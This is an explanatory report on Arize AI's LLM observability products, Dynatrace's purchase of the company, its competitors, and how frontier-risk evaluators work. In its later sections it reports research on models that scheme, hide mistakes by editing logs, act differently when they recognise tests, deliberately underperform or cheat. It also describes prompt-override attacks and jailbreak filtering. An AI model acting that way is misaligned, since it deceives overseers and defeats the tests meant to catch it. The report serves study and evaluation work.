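# Arize AI's place in the LLM observability and AI assurance market

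## What Arize sells and who owns it

Arize AI is an American company that makes software for recording each step an AI application takes and scoring how well it did. Its customers include Wayfair, Tripadvisor and PagerDuty. They are typically deployers, companies that build a language model into a product or use one in their work, rather than developers, which train the models. Dynatrace, a much larger seller of software-monitoring tools, agreed in August 2026 to buy Arize for $915 million and had completed the purchase by early October.

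Arize's business depends on the fact that AI applications can fail while every server reports success. Engineers use ordinary monitoring to detect problems such as a server that stops answering, a page that takes ten seconds to load, or an error code. When a web request goes through, the server returns the code 200, for "OK". Arize AI's *Arize AX or Arize Phoenix* points out that an AI agent can return that code after calling the wrong tool or using out-of-date information. In *What Is AI Observability?*, Imoh (2026) describes a successful request in which a coding assistant, asked to fix a bug, returns code containing a new one.

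The fault may also lie outside the model. Dynatrace lists other possible causes, including a slow upstream service, a changed data source and a failed tool. So a team has to notice that an answer was wrong, which is already hard, and then find which part of the system caused the error.

### A refund that went wrong

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can act through other software as well as write text. A customer complains that a $400 order arrived without its $40 lamp. The shop's policy is to refund the price of the missing item, but the agent refunds the full $400 and apologises.

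Observability means recording enough of what a running system does to find out why it behaved as it did. For an AI application, the basic record is a trace, which covers one run from the request to the final result. Each step in a trace is called a span, and the shop's trace has five spans.

| Span | What happened | Time | Tokens in / out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The message arrives and the shop's software attaches the order record | 0.02 s | none | Success |
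| Policy search | A search finds the paragraph on missing items | 0.18 s | none | Success |
| Model call | The model reads all this and asks for a $400 refund | 1.90 s | 1,850 / 60 | Success |
| Refund call | The payment service sends $400 | 0.35 s | none | Success |
| Reply | The model writes an apology and confirms the refund | 1.25 s | 1,960 / 70 | Success |

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Model providers usually charge by the token, so token counts also track cost. This run took 3.7 seconds and used 3,940 tokens.

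Ordinary monitoring records the right-hand column and the times, and the agent looks healthy on both because the payment service received a valid instruction and carried it out. An engineer who opens the trace can also see that the search found the correct paragraph and that the order record, with both prices, reached the model. The mistake therefore happened at the model call, where the model used the order total as the price of the lamp. If the search had instead fetched an old policy that promised full refunds, the customer would have received the same $400, but the shop would need a different fix.

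A shop with thousands of conversations a day cannot read every trace, so it can use evaluators, which are tests that score a trace or a span. An evaluator can be code, a person's review or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades the output against written criteria. The shop might give a judge the policy paragraph, the order record and the amount paid, and have it check whether the refund matches the policy. A competent judge would fail the run and explain that the policy allowed $40.

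The judge's verdict depends heavily on what it is given to read. A judge given only the agent's closing message would probably pass it, because the apology is courteous and internally consistent. Judges also make errors, and a few lines of code comparing two numbers would catch this particular fault more cheaply and consistently. The judge is more useful when applying the policy requires interpreting language, such as deciding whether a scratch the customer describes as "barely visible" counts as damage.

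These evaluators score the finished trace, after the $400 has been paid. To stop the payment, the shop needs a guardrail, a check that can block or change an output or action before it takes effect. It would sit between the model call and the refund call and hold back any refund larger than the price of the missing item. The comparison could use the same code as before, run earlier. But the customer would have to wait while the check runs, and a false alarm would delay a legitimate refund instead of only putting a wrong mark in a log.

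Traces also have more routine uses. Imoh describes an application that sends a model all 50 pages of a document to find one sentence, which raises the cost without causing an error. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, engineers also compare traces from before and after a change of prompt or model to check whether quality has dropped.

If the shop does all of this, it has checked its own product, which is worth doing but falls short of assurance. Assurance means gathering and communicating evidence that gives someone else, such as the shop's bank, an insurer or a regulator, justified confidence in a system. If the shop told its bank that 99.8% of refunds had passed evaluation, the bank would want to know who wrote the criteria, which conversations the shop had scored, how often the judge agreed with a human reviewer, and whether anybody had left out a bad week.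 Traces help answer these questions, but even with a better tool, the shop still chooses the criteria and the sample and holds the records.

### AX and Phoenix

Arize's two main products support the same workflow. A team captures traces from its application, evaluates them, collects informative examples into a dataset, tests a changed prompt or model on that dataset, and releases whichever version does better. The furniture shop would save the lamp conversation as a test case and run every later version of its agent against it.

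Phoenix is the free product. A team installs it on its own machines and handles deployment, scaling, upgrades and repairs itself. Phoenix records model calls, searches and tool use, and includes components engineers can use to build and run their own evaluations.

AX is Arize's paid product. Arize usually runs it as an online service, although customers can also host it themselves. Subscribers get support with guaranteed service levels, finer control over who may see which data, evaluators that run continuously on live traffic, and more automation. Arize AI's *Agent Observability, Evaluation & Improvement Platform* advertises Alyx, an assistant that runs evaluations and debugs agents, and Signal, which searches traces for problems and drafts fixes for an engineer to review.

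In its guide, Arize presents the choice between Phoenix and AX as a matter of who operates the software. It says Phoenix can serve as a permanent production system, but concedes that AX is the more mature option at high volume. Arize says many teams use both, with Phoenix on developers' own machines and AX as the shared record of what happens in production. Dynatrace describes Phoenix slightly differently, placing it in "development and model iteration" and inviting engineers to start there and scale up to the full Dynatrace platform, which suggests that Phoenix is also a sales channel.

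In 2025 Phoenix was source-available rather than open source by the usual definition, although Arize calls it "fully open-source". Its licence that year, the Elastic License 2.0, was written by the search-software company Elastic. It lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute the code for free, but they may not offer the software to third parties as a hosted or managed service that provides a substantial part of its features, disable or get around functions protected by a licence key, or remove copyright and licensing notices. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition, does not accept licences that forbid particular kinds of use, such as offering a hosted service.

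The distinction hardly matters to the furniture shop, which may run Phoenix for its own agent indefinitely. It matters to anyone who wants to sell hosted Phoenix in competition with AX. It would also matter if a future owner let Phoenix decline, because outsiders could maintain a copy of the code but could not fund that work by selling the software as a service.

Arize's trace format is more open than its product. It builds on OpenTelemetry, a shared open format for traces that software teams already use for conventional programs. Each span has a name, start and end times, a status, a pointer to the span that triggered it, and a list of labelled values. OpenTelemetry leaves teams largely free to choose the labels, so two teams could easily record the same model call in incompatible ways. OpenInference, which Arize created and maintains, is a set of conventions that extends the format to AI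 applications. It specifies names for model calls, document searches and tool calls, and labels for the prompt, the response and the token counts.

If a company's engineers add OpenInference recording to their agent, they can send the traces to Phoenix, AX or another tool that reads the format, without rewriting the agent. This makes it easier for customers to leave Arize, but the conventions cover only the traces, so a company that left would still have to rebuild its judges, review queues and dashboards elsewhere.

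It is hard to tell from outside how widely people use Arize's products. The company advertises a trillion spans processed, a billion evaluations a year and five million downloads a month. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Even spread over all six years of Arize's existence, a trillion spans comes to about 170 billion a year, or 170 for every evaluation. Customers seem to record far more than they evaluate, though the ratio is only suggestive because one evaluation can cover a whole trace with many spans.

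### From start-up to subsidiary

Jason Lopatecki and Aparna Dhinakaran founded Arize in 2020, when the models that companies wanted to monitor were conventional machine-learning systems, such as those that flag suspicious card payments or forecast demand for a product. Monitoring such systems means checking whether incoming data still resembles the training data and whether predictions stay accurate. These numerical checks do not carry over well to a system that writes paragraphs and issues refunds. Arize launched Phoenix in 2023, as its market turned to language models, and has since refocused its marketing on agents.

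In February 2025, Arize AI raised $70 million in a Series C, a later-stage venture round. The company called it the largest investment ever in AI observability. Adams Street Partners led the round, and Microsoft's venture fund, PagerDuty and Datadog took part. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Arize Acquisition* remarks on Datadog's investment because Datadog competes directly with Dynatrace, which would own Arize some twenty months later.

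The funding announcement also had a passage headed "Independence Matters". Arize meant independence from the makers of models and agent-building kits, so that customers could use any model or kit and still trust Arize's measurements. The sale to Dynatrace ended Arize's independence as a company, but this other kind can survive because Dynatrace's main business is monitoring.

On August 13, Dynatrace (2026) announced its agreement to acquire Arize for $915 million. About $815 million was cash, and the rest was share awards replacing those held by Arize employees who joined Dynatrace. Both founders were to join Dynatrace, where Lopatecki would still lead the Arize team, reporting to the chief executive, Rick McConnell. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported the completion on October 2.

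Dynatrace gave several reasons for buying Arize. It expects AI observability to be a market of more than $10 billion by 2030, and it wants to reach developers, who increasingly pick the tools their employers later pay for. Its most substantive reason is that engineers who build agents evaluate them in one set of tools, while the people who keep the servers running work in another. When an agent starts giving bad answers, neither group can see the whole path from prompt to hardware.

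Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development* that Dynatrace's existing AI product covered standard metrics but did not look at what models actually wrote. In the refund example, Dynatrace could already report the 3.7 seconds, and it bought Arize to be able to notice the $400. An Omdia survey of 400 IT professionals and developers provides some evidence that buyers want both in one place. In it, 49% rated monitoring AI on the same platform as their other systems as important, just behind the 53% who chose core measures such as accuracy and cost.

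Before the deal closed, Dynatrace told users of the free tools that it intended to support Phoenix and help maintain OpenInference. It said both would continue to operate independently and that nothing would change "immediately". These statements included no dates or budgets.

### What Arize earns

Arize published no revenue figure while it was independent, and NAND Research notes that it did not disclose its number of paying customers either. Its revenue can be estimated from Dynatrace's forecasts. In August, Dynatrace said the purchase would add about two percentage points to the growth of its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions, in the fiscal year ending March 2027. Dynatrace (2026) reported ARR of $2,053.6 million at the end of March 2026, and two per cent of that is about $41 million. The purchase price is about 22 times that amount.

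The $41 million figure is a forecast for the end of the fiscal year, not Arize's size on the day of the sale. *Dynatrace (NYSE:DT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.05 EPS* (Wallace, 2026), which summarizes the call on Dynatrace's November results, reports that Dynatrace expected Arize to bring about $25 million of ARR at closing and $40 million by year-end. The price was about 37 times the first figure and about 23 times the second. Dynatrace excludes month-to-month contracts and charges for extra usage from its ARR, so Arize's total sales may be somewhat higher if Dynatrace calculated Arize's ARR the same way.

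Both multiples are high. Dynatrace itself was worth $13.79 billion at its November 3 share price, less than seven times its March ARR. The price for Arize makes sense only if Arize grows very fast, and going from $25 million to $40 million in about six months would be 60% growth. Some of that growth may come from Dynatrace's sales force, which had already found several opportunities to sell Arize's products to existing customers.

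Arize currently costs more than it brings in. Dynatrace expects the purchase to lower its operating margin for the year, excluding share-based pay, by about 1.75 percentage points. Based on the roughly $2.3 billion in revenue that Dynatrace forecast in May, a rough estimate is that Arize will reduce operating profit by $35 million to $40 million over the half-year after closing.

Dynatrace's stock fell 15% after the November results. International Business Times' *Dynatrace Stock Tumbles 15% as Profit Outlook Cut Overshadows Strong Second Quarter* (2026) attributed the fall to lower forecasts for full-year profit and cash flow. Arize accounts for part of the thinner margin. New ARR was also disappointing, though Arize had no part in that. Dynatrace added $70 million in the quarter, no more than a year earlier, because several large customers had put off expanding their contracts.

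## How Arize compares with its competitors

Several of Arize's rivals sell much the same workflow, and the growth that Dynatrace paid for has to come in competition with them. Datadog and Splunk, like Dynatrace, sell general monitoring suites and have added AI products to them. LangSmith, Langfuse and Weave are tracing tools for developers. Fiddler and Arthur specialise in monitoring and governance. Patronus used to sell evaluators and has moved to simulated environments for training and testing agents.

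Most of these products record traces and run LLM judges. They differ more in who owns them, whether their code is open, whether customers can run them on their own machines (self-hosting), and whether they depend on one framework, the ready-made code engineers use to build an agent. Their evaluators also vary in depth, and only some products can block an action as well as record it. Vendors change their features every few months, so a year in brackets below shows which year's version of the product an entry describes.

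| Product | Owner | Code and self-hosting | Frameworks | Evaluators | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arize (AX and Phoenix) | Dynatrace | Phoenix source-available, self-hosted; AX proprietary, with self-hosting possible | Any | Code, human review and LLM judges; AX runs them continuously | Records guardrail checks; the customer's own application blocks |
| Datadog LLM Observability | Datadog | Proprietary, hosted by Datadog (2025) | Any (2025) | Ready-made checks and custom LLM judges (2025) | Through a separate product, AI Guard (2025) |
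| Splunk Agent Observability, formerly Galileo | Cisco | Proprietary, with private installation possible (2025) | Any (2025) | LLM judges and small purpose-built scoring models (2025) | Advertised for actions, in real time |
| LangSmith | LangChain | Proprietary; self-hosting only on the Enterprise plan | Any, but deepest for LangChain's own | Code, LLM judges and judges trained by LangChain | Gateway (beta) enforces spending and rate limits and redacts text |
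| Langfuse | ClickHouse | Core open source; self-hosting on every plan | Any | Code and LLM judges | Gateway (beta) controls access and tracks cost |
| Weave | CoreWeave | Open code; self-hosting with a commercial licence (2025) | Any (2025) | Code and LLM judges (2025) | Returns scores on which an application can act (2025) |
| Fiddler | Independent | Proprietary, with private installation possible (2025) | Any (2025) | Its own small scoring models (2025) | Guardrails for prompts and responses (2025) |
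| Arthur | Independent | Open-source evaluation engine, self-hosted (2025) | Any (2025) | Checks for invented facts, toxic text and leaked personal data (2025) | Guardrails for prompts and responses (2025) |
| Patronus | Independent | Proprietary, with some openly released judge models (2025) | Any (2025) | Its own judge models (2025); now also scored tasks in simulations | Simulations run before release, so they block nothing live |

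### Recording an action and stopping it

Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails* says that the customer's application, not Arize AX, blocks requests. The furniture shop would therefore build its check on refunds into its own software. AX would record each check as a span, including the decision and the delay the check caused.

That record is useful for tuning. The guide describes a support assistant that screens messages for attempts to override its instructions. A strict word filter stops the attacks but also blocks a customer who asks the shop to "ignore the duplicate charge". A lenient filter lets that customer through but misses a subtler attack. Arize's preferred design sends only the doubtful messages to an LLM judge, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as long as a word filter. The spans show how many attacks each design stopped and how many legitimate customers it refused. The demonstration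 illustrates the method, but its thirteen invented messages are little evidence of how well the filters would hold up against real attackers.

In July 2026, Arize's *Guardrails* page still described "Guards" that could intercept a call to a model. One of them compared each message with examples of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. In Arize's test, it caught 86% of 656 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 14% of 2,000 harmless role-play prompts chosen to resemble attacks. By November 9, the page listed only two options: tracing guardrails that a customer already runs, or attaching one from Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

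A buyer who wants the vendor to do the blocking has a reason to consider Splunk, which advertises that the former Galileo product can "guardrail actions in real-time across 100% of traffic". Splunk gives no error rate or delay with the claim.

LangSmith's gateway is easier to assess because its limits are explicit. It sits between an agent and the company that provides the model. *Introducing LLM Gateway* (Janicki, 2026) presents it as a way to prevent overspending and leaks of personal data instead of logging them afterwards. According to LangChain's documentation, the gateway rejects requests that exceed a spending cap or rate limit, and removes text that matches its personal-data rules before forwarding the rest. None of these rules would have caught the $400 refund, which involved a cheap model call and no forbidden text. The shop would do better with LangGraph, LangChain's free tool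 for linking several agents, which can require a person to approve sensitive actions (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*).

### General monitoring suites

Datadog is the obvious choice for a company that already monitors everything else with Datadog. In the Omdia survey that TechTarget reported, nearly half of the respondents rated a shared platform as important, though stated preferences are weaker evidence than purchases. This preference favours whichever suite a company already has, so it now helps Arize with Dynatrace's customers and hurts it with Datadog's.

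NAND Research rates Datadog's agent monitoring as comparable in breadth to that of the combined Dynatrace and Arize, but with less depth in evaluation. It also calls Splunk's evaluation newer and less specialised than Arize's, but that comparison leaves out Galileo, which Splunk's owner, Cisco, had agreed to buy months earlier. Galileo was founded in 2021 and sold evaluators, production guardrails and monitoring. Cisco did not disclose the price.

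NAND Research expects Arize's integration with Dynatrace to take sustained work over several product cycles, and warns that a shallow version would leave customers with two connected but separate products. Cisco's purchase of Galileo raises the same doubt. In TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*, Steve Koelpin, principal AI observability engineer at a Fortune 50 company, asks whether Galileo will become part of Splunk's normal workflow or "another pane of glass nobody wants to manage". Datadog built its AI module inside its own suite, so a buyer who needs a single system this year has a fairly good case for choosing Datadog.

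### Developers' tracing tools

LangChain started in 2022 as a free framework for building agents and makes its money from LangSmith. In November 2026 it raised $300 million at a $3 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*), up from $1.25 billion about a year earlier. CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, led the round.

LangSmith suits a team that builds with LangChain's frameworks and wants the same company to host its agent, trace it and suggest fixes. Such a team can turn on tracing by changing one setting. NAND Research considers LangSmith narrower than Arize because of its close ties to LangChain. That objection is weaker now because LangSmith accepts OpenTelemetry traces from applications built without LangChain, as its competitor Langfuse acknowledges. Hosting is a larger restriction. LangChain's *Self-hosted LangSmith* describes self-hosting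 as an add-on to the Enterprise plan for its "largest, most security-conscious customers". A small clinic that must keep patient conversations on its own servers would find Phoenix or Langfuse much easier to obtain.

Langfuse is the closest substitute for Phoenix. Its core is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code. They can also offer it as a hosted service, which Phoenix's licence forbids. A company can run the whole core product for free. Langfuse's *Enterprise License Key* lists the features that self-hosting companies must pay for, including audit logs and data retention rules, which a bank's compliance department is likely to ask about.

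Langfuse's other attraction is its price. In its own example, a team of five records 500,000 traces a month, each with ten spans and one evaluation score, and pays Langfuse $621 or LangChain $3,895. The low number of spans favors Langfuse, which charges for every span, while LangChain charges by the trace. At Langfuse's undiscounted rate, the two bills would be equal at about 90 spans per trace, and volume discounts raise that number. The furniture shop, with five spans per trace, would save a lot. The operator of a coding agent that works for hours might not, since Langfuse describes agent traces growing to thousands of spans.

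Evaluating traces can cost more than recording them. In August 2026 LangChain introduced judges it had trained itself, starting with one that looks for apparent errors, at 1.5 cents per successful evaluation. Scoring all 500,000 traces would cost $7,500 a month, nearly twice the rest of the LangSmith bill. Few teams will want to do that, so choosing which traces to score becomes a budget decision as well as a statistical one.

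Weave comes from Weights & Biases, a company owned by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Weights & Biases' original product records the experiments researchers run while training models. A team that trains or adapts its own models and already uses that product can add Weave to see a model's behavior in an application alongside its training records. A deployer that only calls someone else's model gets little of this benefit.

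### Specialists in governance and simulation

Like Arize, Fiddler and Arthur began by monitoring conventional machine-learning models. Fiddler raised $30 million in January 2026, and NAND Research judges its model evaluation equal to or deeper than Arize's for some uses. Fiddler best suits a bank or insurer whose risk department must review both credit models and chatbots and wants a product designed for that review. Arize AX also monitors conventional models, so such a buyer should compare the two products on its own data.

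Arthur now concentrates on discovering and governing agents, which come before tracing. Arize can trace an agent only after an engineer has added recording code to it. If a marketing department connects an agent to the customer database without telling anyone, Arize will receive no spans from it, and the dashboard will show no sign of a problem. A discovery tool searches a company's systems for such agents so that someone can take responsibility for each one and decide what it may do. A large company that doesn't know how many agents it has should probably start with a discovery tool, and could still use Arize for the agents it finds.

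Patronus has moved furthest from the others. Two former Meta researchers, Anand Kannappan and Rebecca Qian, founded it in 2023 to sell evaluators, including a judge model that detects when an answer contradicts its source documents. It has since shifted to simulated environments, and it raised $50 million in June 2026.

A simulated environment is a practice version of the place where an agent will work. For the furniture shop, it would contain a mock order database, a payment service that moves no money, and a customer played by software. The agent receives a task, such as resolving the complaint about the missing lamp, and chooses its own steps. A scoring program then checks the result and might find that the agent paid out $400 from the mock account when the policy allowed $40. The shop could use the score as a test result, while a company training a model can use it as a reward, repeating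 thousands of such tasks and adjusting the model towards behaviour that scores well.

This makes Patronus a weak substitute for Arize once an agent is live, but a better choice for a developer that needs practice tasks or a deployer that has no real traffic yet. With simulated customers, the agent can practise only on problems that someone has thought of, such as the missing lamp, whereas Arize's records include complaints that nobody anticipated.

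### Does Arize lead?

Dynatrace called Arize "the category leader in AI Observability" when it announced the purchase, and Arize (2026) used nearly the same words in Lopatecki's message about the sale, but neither gave a measure to support this. Dynatrace also made a more checkable claim, that Arize is the only platform both native to open source and independent of any framework or model provider. Langfuse fits that description at least as well, because it has more than 100 integrations and its core has a licence that, unlike Phoenix's, meets the usual definition of open source.

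Arize trails its competitors in downloads. NAND Research gives Phoenix more than 2 million a month, and Arize advertises 5 million. ClickHouse (2026) reported more than 23.1 million monthly installs of Langfuse's developer kit when it announced its purchase of Langfuse that January. LangChain reported 90 million monthly downloads in October 2025, but that figure covers its two free frameworks, and many people who install those never open LangSmith. Automated systems inflate all of these counts, perhaps by different amounts.

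Customer counts are also hard to compare. LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith and 35% of the Fortune 500, about 175 companies, use its "services", which may include the free ones. Langfuse's Fortune 500 count rose from 63 in January 2026 to 129 in November. One engineer with a free account could be enough for a company to be included in these counts. Arize has not published its number of paying customers, so buyers cannot compare the three companies' customer bases.

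Sale prices and valuations measure investors' expectations. Dynatrace paid $915 million for all of Arize, while LangChain was valued at $3 billion in a round in which investors bought only part of the company. Such investors often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack, which can make the headline valuation higher than what a buyer would pay for the whole company. LangChain's valuation also reflects its hosting and other services for agents. Even so, the threefold gap suggests that Arize doesn't lead by a clear margin.

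Revenue would be the best basis for comparison, and Dynatrace's forecast allows a rough estimate of Arize's market share. Dynatrace expects the AI observability market to exceed $10 billion by 2030 but names no source for the figure. Three days before announcing the deal, McConnell told an investor conference that the sector was growing at 40% to 50% a year. At those rates, reaching $10 billion in 2030 implies a market of roughly $2 billion to $2.6 billion in 2026. Arize had about $25 million of annual recurring revenue when the deal closed, or around 1% of that market.

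The $10 billion forecast probably covers much more than Arize sells. Dynatrace's definition of AI observability includes the performance of the chips that run the models and the health of the surrounding infrastructure. If so, the forecast is a poor measure of demand for evaluators. A company with 1% of a market could still be its largest specialist if the rest were very fragmented, but that explanation is less likely. Arize is an established competitor with large customers, but the public figures don't show that it leads the market, and most of them come from companies with a commercial interest.

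### Neutrality after the takeovers

Companies that use these tools give them the text of their customers' conversations and rely on them to compare suppliers, so they have reason to care what else a tool's owner sells. Cisco, ClickHouse, CoreWeave and Dynatrace each bought one of these tools or its maker, and TechTarget mentions similar purchases by ServiceNow and Snowflake.

Datadog has the most complicated position because it competes with Arize and LangSmith but has also invested in Arize, LangChain and Patronus. Particle.news' *LangChain Secures $125 Million Series B at $1.25 Billion Valuation* lists it among LangChain's backers in 2025, together with Cisco's venture fund. NAND Research says the Arize stake let Datadog see Arize's technology and plans until the sale to Dynatrace. There is no public sign that Datadog misused that knowledge or that investing gave it access to customers'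 traces. Datadog's investments are more a commercial problem for the start-ups than a privacy problem for their users, though users might fairly wonder how hard a start-up will compete with its own shareholder.

The venture firm IVP's *LangChain the platform for the enterprise AI agent era* describes neutrality as one of LangChain's winning qualities, and compares it with the neutrality between cloud providers that led IVP to back Datadog. This neutrality lets customers use any supplier's models, and it has mostly survived the takeovers. Selling models isn't Dynatrace's main business, so it gains little if Arize's scores favour one of them. CoreWeave has a more direct interest because it earns money when customers run models on its machines. A Weave user comparing a model hosted by CoreWeave with one hosted elsewhere should choose the test cases and the judge independently.

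Ownership alone is a poor guide to how a vendor uses customer data. LangChain is independent, but its terms are more troubling than those of Langfuse, which belongs to a database company. Langfuse says it does not train models on customer data. It reports that from December 1, 2026, LangChain may train models on the traces of customers on its self-serve plans unless they opt out, and that opting out later stops only future use. Enterprise contracts exclude such training. Because Langfuse competes with LangChain, a customer should read LangChain's terms directly.

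Sellers mainly answer worries about ownership by saying that customers can leave. Dynatrace promises that engineers can start with Phoenix "without vendor lock-in" and that the same OpenInference recording will work on its full platform. Langfuse's founders say in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse* (Clemens, Marc and Max, 2026) that Langfuse will stay open source and self-hostable, with no planned changes to its licence. They add that it already ran on ClickHouse's database, so the new owner has every incentive to keep it fast and reliable.

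Self-hosting is the stronger half of this reply. A company that runs Phoenix or Langfuse on its own machines can keep its traces away from the vendor. No later owner can withdraw the MIT licence from Langfuse code already released under it, so if ClickHouse neglected Langfuse, another firm could sell a maintained version. Phoenix's licence is more restrictive and gives its users less protection.

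Open formats help more with sending new traces to a different vendor than with moving old ones. Langfuse advises customers leaving LangSmith to redirect new traces, copy their datasets, rebuild their judges and leave old traces in LangSmith until they expire. LangSmith's hosted service keeps traces for at most 180 days, and accounts opened since August 3, 2026 need an Enterprise plan to export them in bulk. A shop that relied on that service and saved no copy would have no trace to examine if a customer disputed a refund after seven months.

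## How frontier-risk evaluators differ from commercial tool makers

Arize and its competitors help companies find out whether their own applications work. A smaller group of organisations, the frontier-risk evaluators, tests whether a leading model could cause severe harm through misuse or its own behaviour. These evaluators work mostly with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models other companies then pay to use in their applications.

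The two kinds of evaluator would test the refund agent differently. The furniture shop's evaluator compares $400 with $40 and fails the run. A frontier-risk evaluator would test whether the model reports its mistakes or hides them. It might put the same model in charge of refunds at an invented company, let it discover that it has overpaid a customer, and give it permission to edit the payment log. A shop might accept one hidden overpayment in 500 runs, but the frontier-risk evaluator would read that run line by line, because the developer may be about to use the same model to write its security software.

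Neither result can replace the other, because a model that never touches the log can still misread an order total, and a model that gets every refund right may be able to break into the payment service.

| Question | Deployer with a commercial tool | Frontier-risk evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What does it examine? | One application, with its prompts, data and tools | The underlying model and, increasingly, the developer's training and safeguards |
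| What does it ask? | Does the application do its job? | Could the model cause severe harm? |
| Does the model behave the same when tested? | Usually assumed; live traffic soon exposes a difference | An open question, and part of the work |
| What can it see? | Whatever the application records, but not the inside of a rented model | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| Who pays, and who may publish? | The deployer pays and keeps the results | Donors, governments or the developer pay; the evaluator often publishes, within limits |
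| What does the result inform? | Whether to fix, release or withdraw a version | Whether to train, use or release a model, and how worried outsiders should be |

Evaluators cannot always separate a model from its application. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports her remark that better tools could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

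### Who does this work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It used to measure mainly what agents could do on a computer, but it now also studies whether they might take actions nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers.

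Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Scheming research* lists tests it ran for OpenAI in July 2026, which compared GPT-5.6 with earlier models and pre-release versions on deception, scheming and sabotage.

Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that investigates incidents and evaluates models for problems such as rogue agents, manipulation and risks to children. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that the British and American institutes, METR and Apollo Research had worked with it on outside testing. OpenAI gave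 its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate.

Some evaluators specialize in misuse. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* how the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that the added risk from known weapons was very small but not negligible.

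### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, which no deployer would use a monitoring tool to find out. The answer matters for safety because a developer whose models improve faster has less time to test each one and fix any problems found.

METR's team spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing on October 29, and did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

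The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size, and the 80% figure is closer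 to informed opinion than to measurement.

METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf to give the committee the full report and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

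METR also reviews the arguments that developers make about their own models. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the risk from the models of July 2026 was still low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

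No dashboard would have produced these findings, because METR was judging whether a written argument followed from its evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured this by asking models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The models studied are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

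A second experiment suggests that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deceiving its users and developers. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this belief made covert behaviour rarer, so an unknown part of the improvement may exist only in tests.

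This problem affects a check on refunds much less, because the shop's evaluator reads traces of real transactions and the agent has no test to notice. If the agent did well before release and badly with customers, the traces would probably show it within days, at the cost of some refunds. Someone looking for sabotage can't wait for traces from live use, and a scheming model that recognised the test would produce the same clean result as a safe one.

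Evaluators can partly check whether a model's test results are misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR judged this unlikely, though the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. These checks work only while a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour, and only if the developer answers truthfully.

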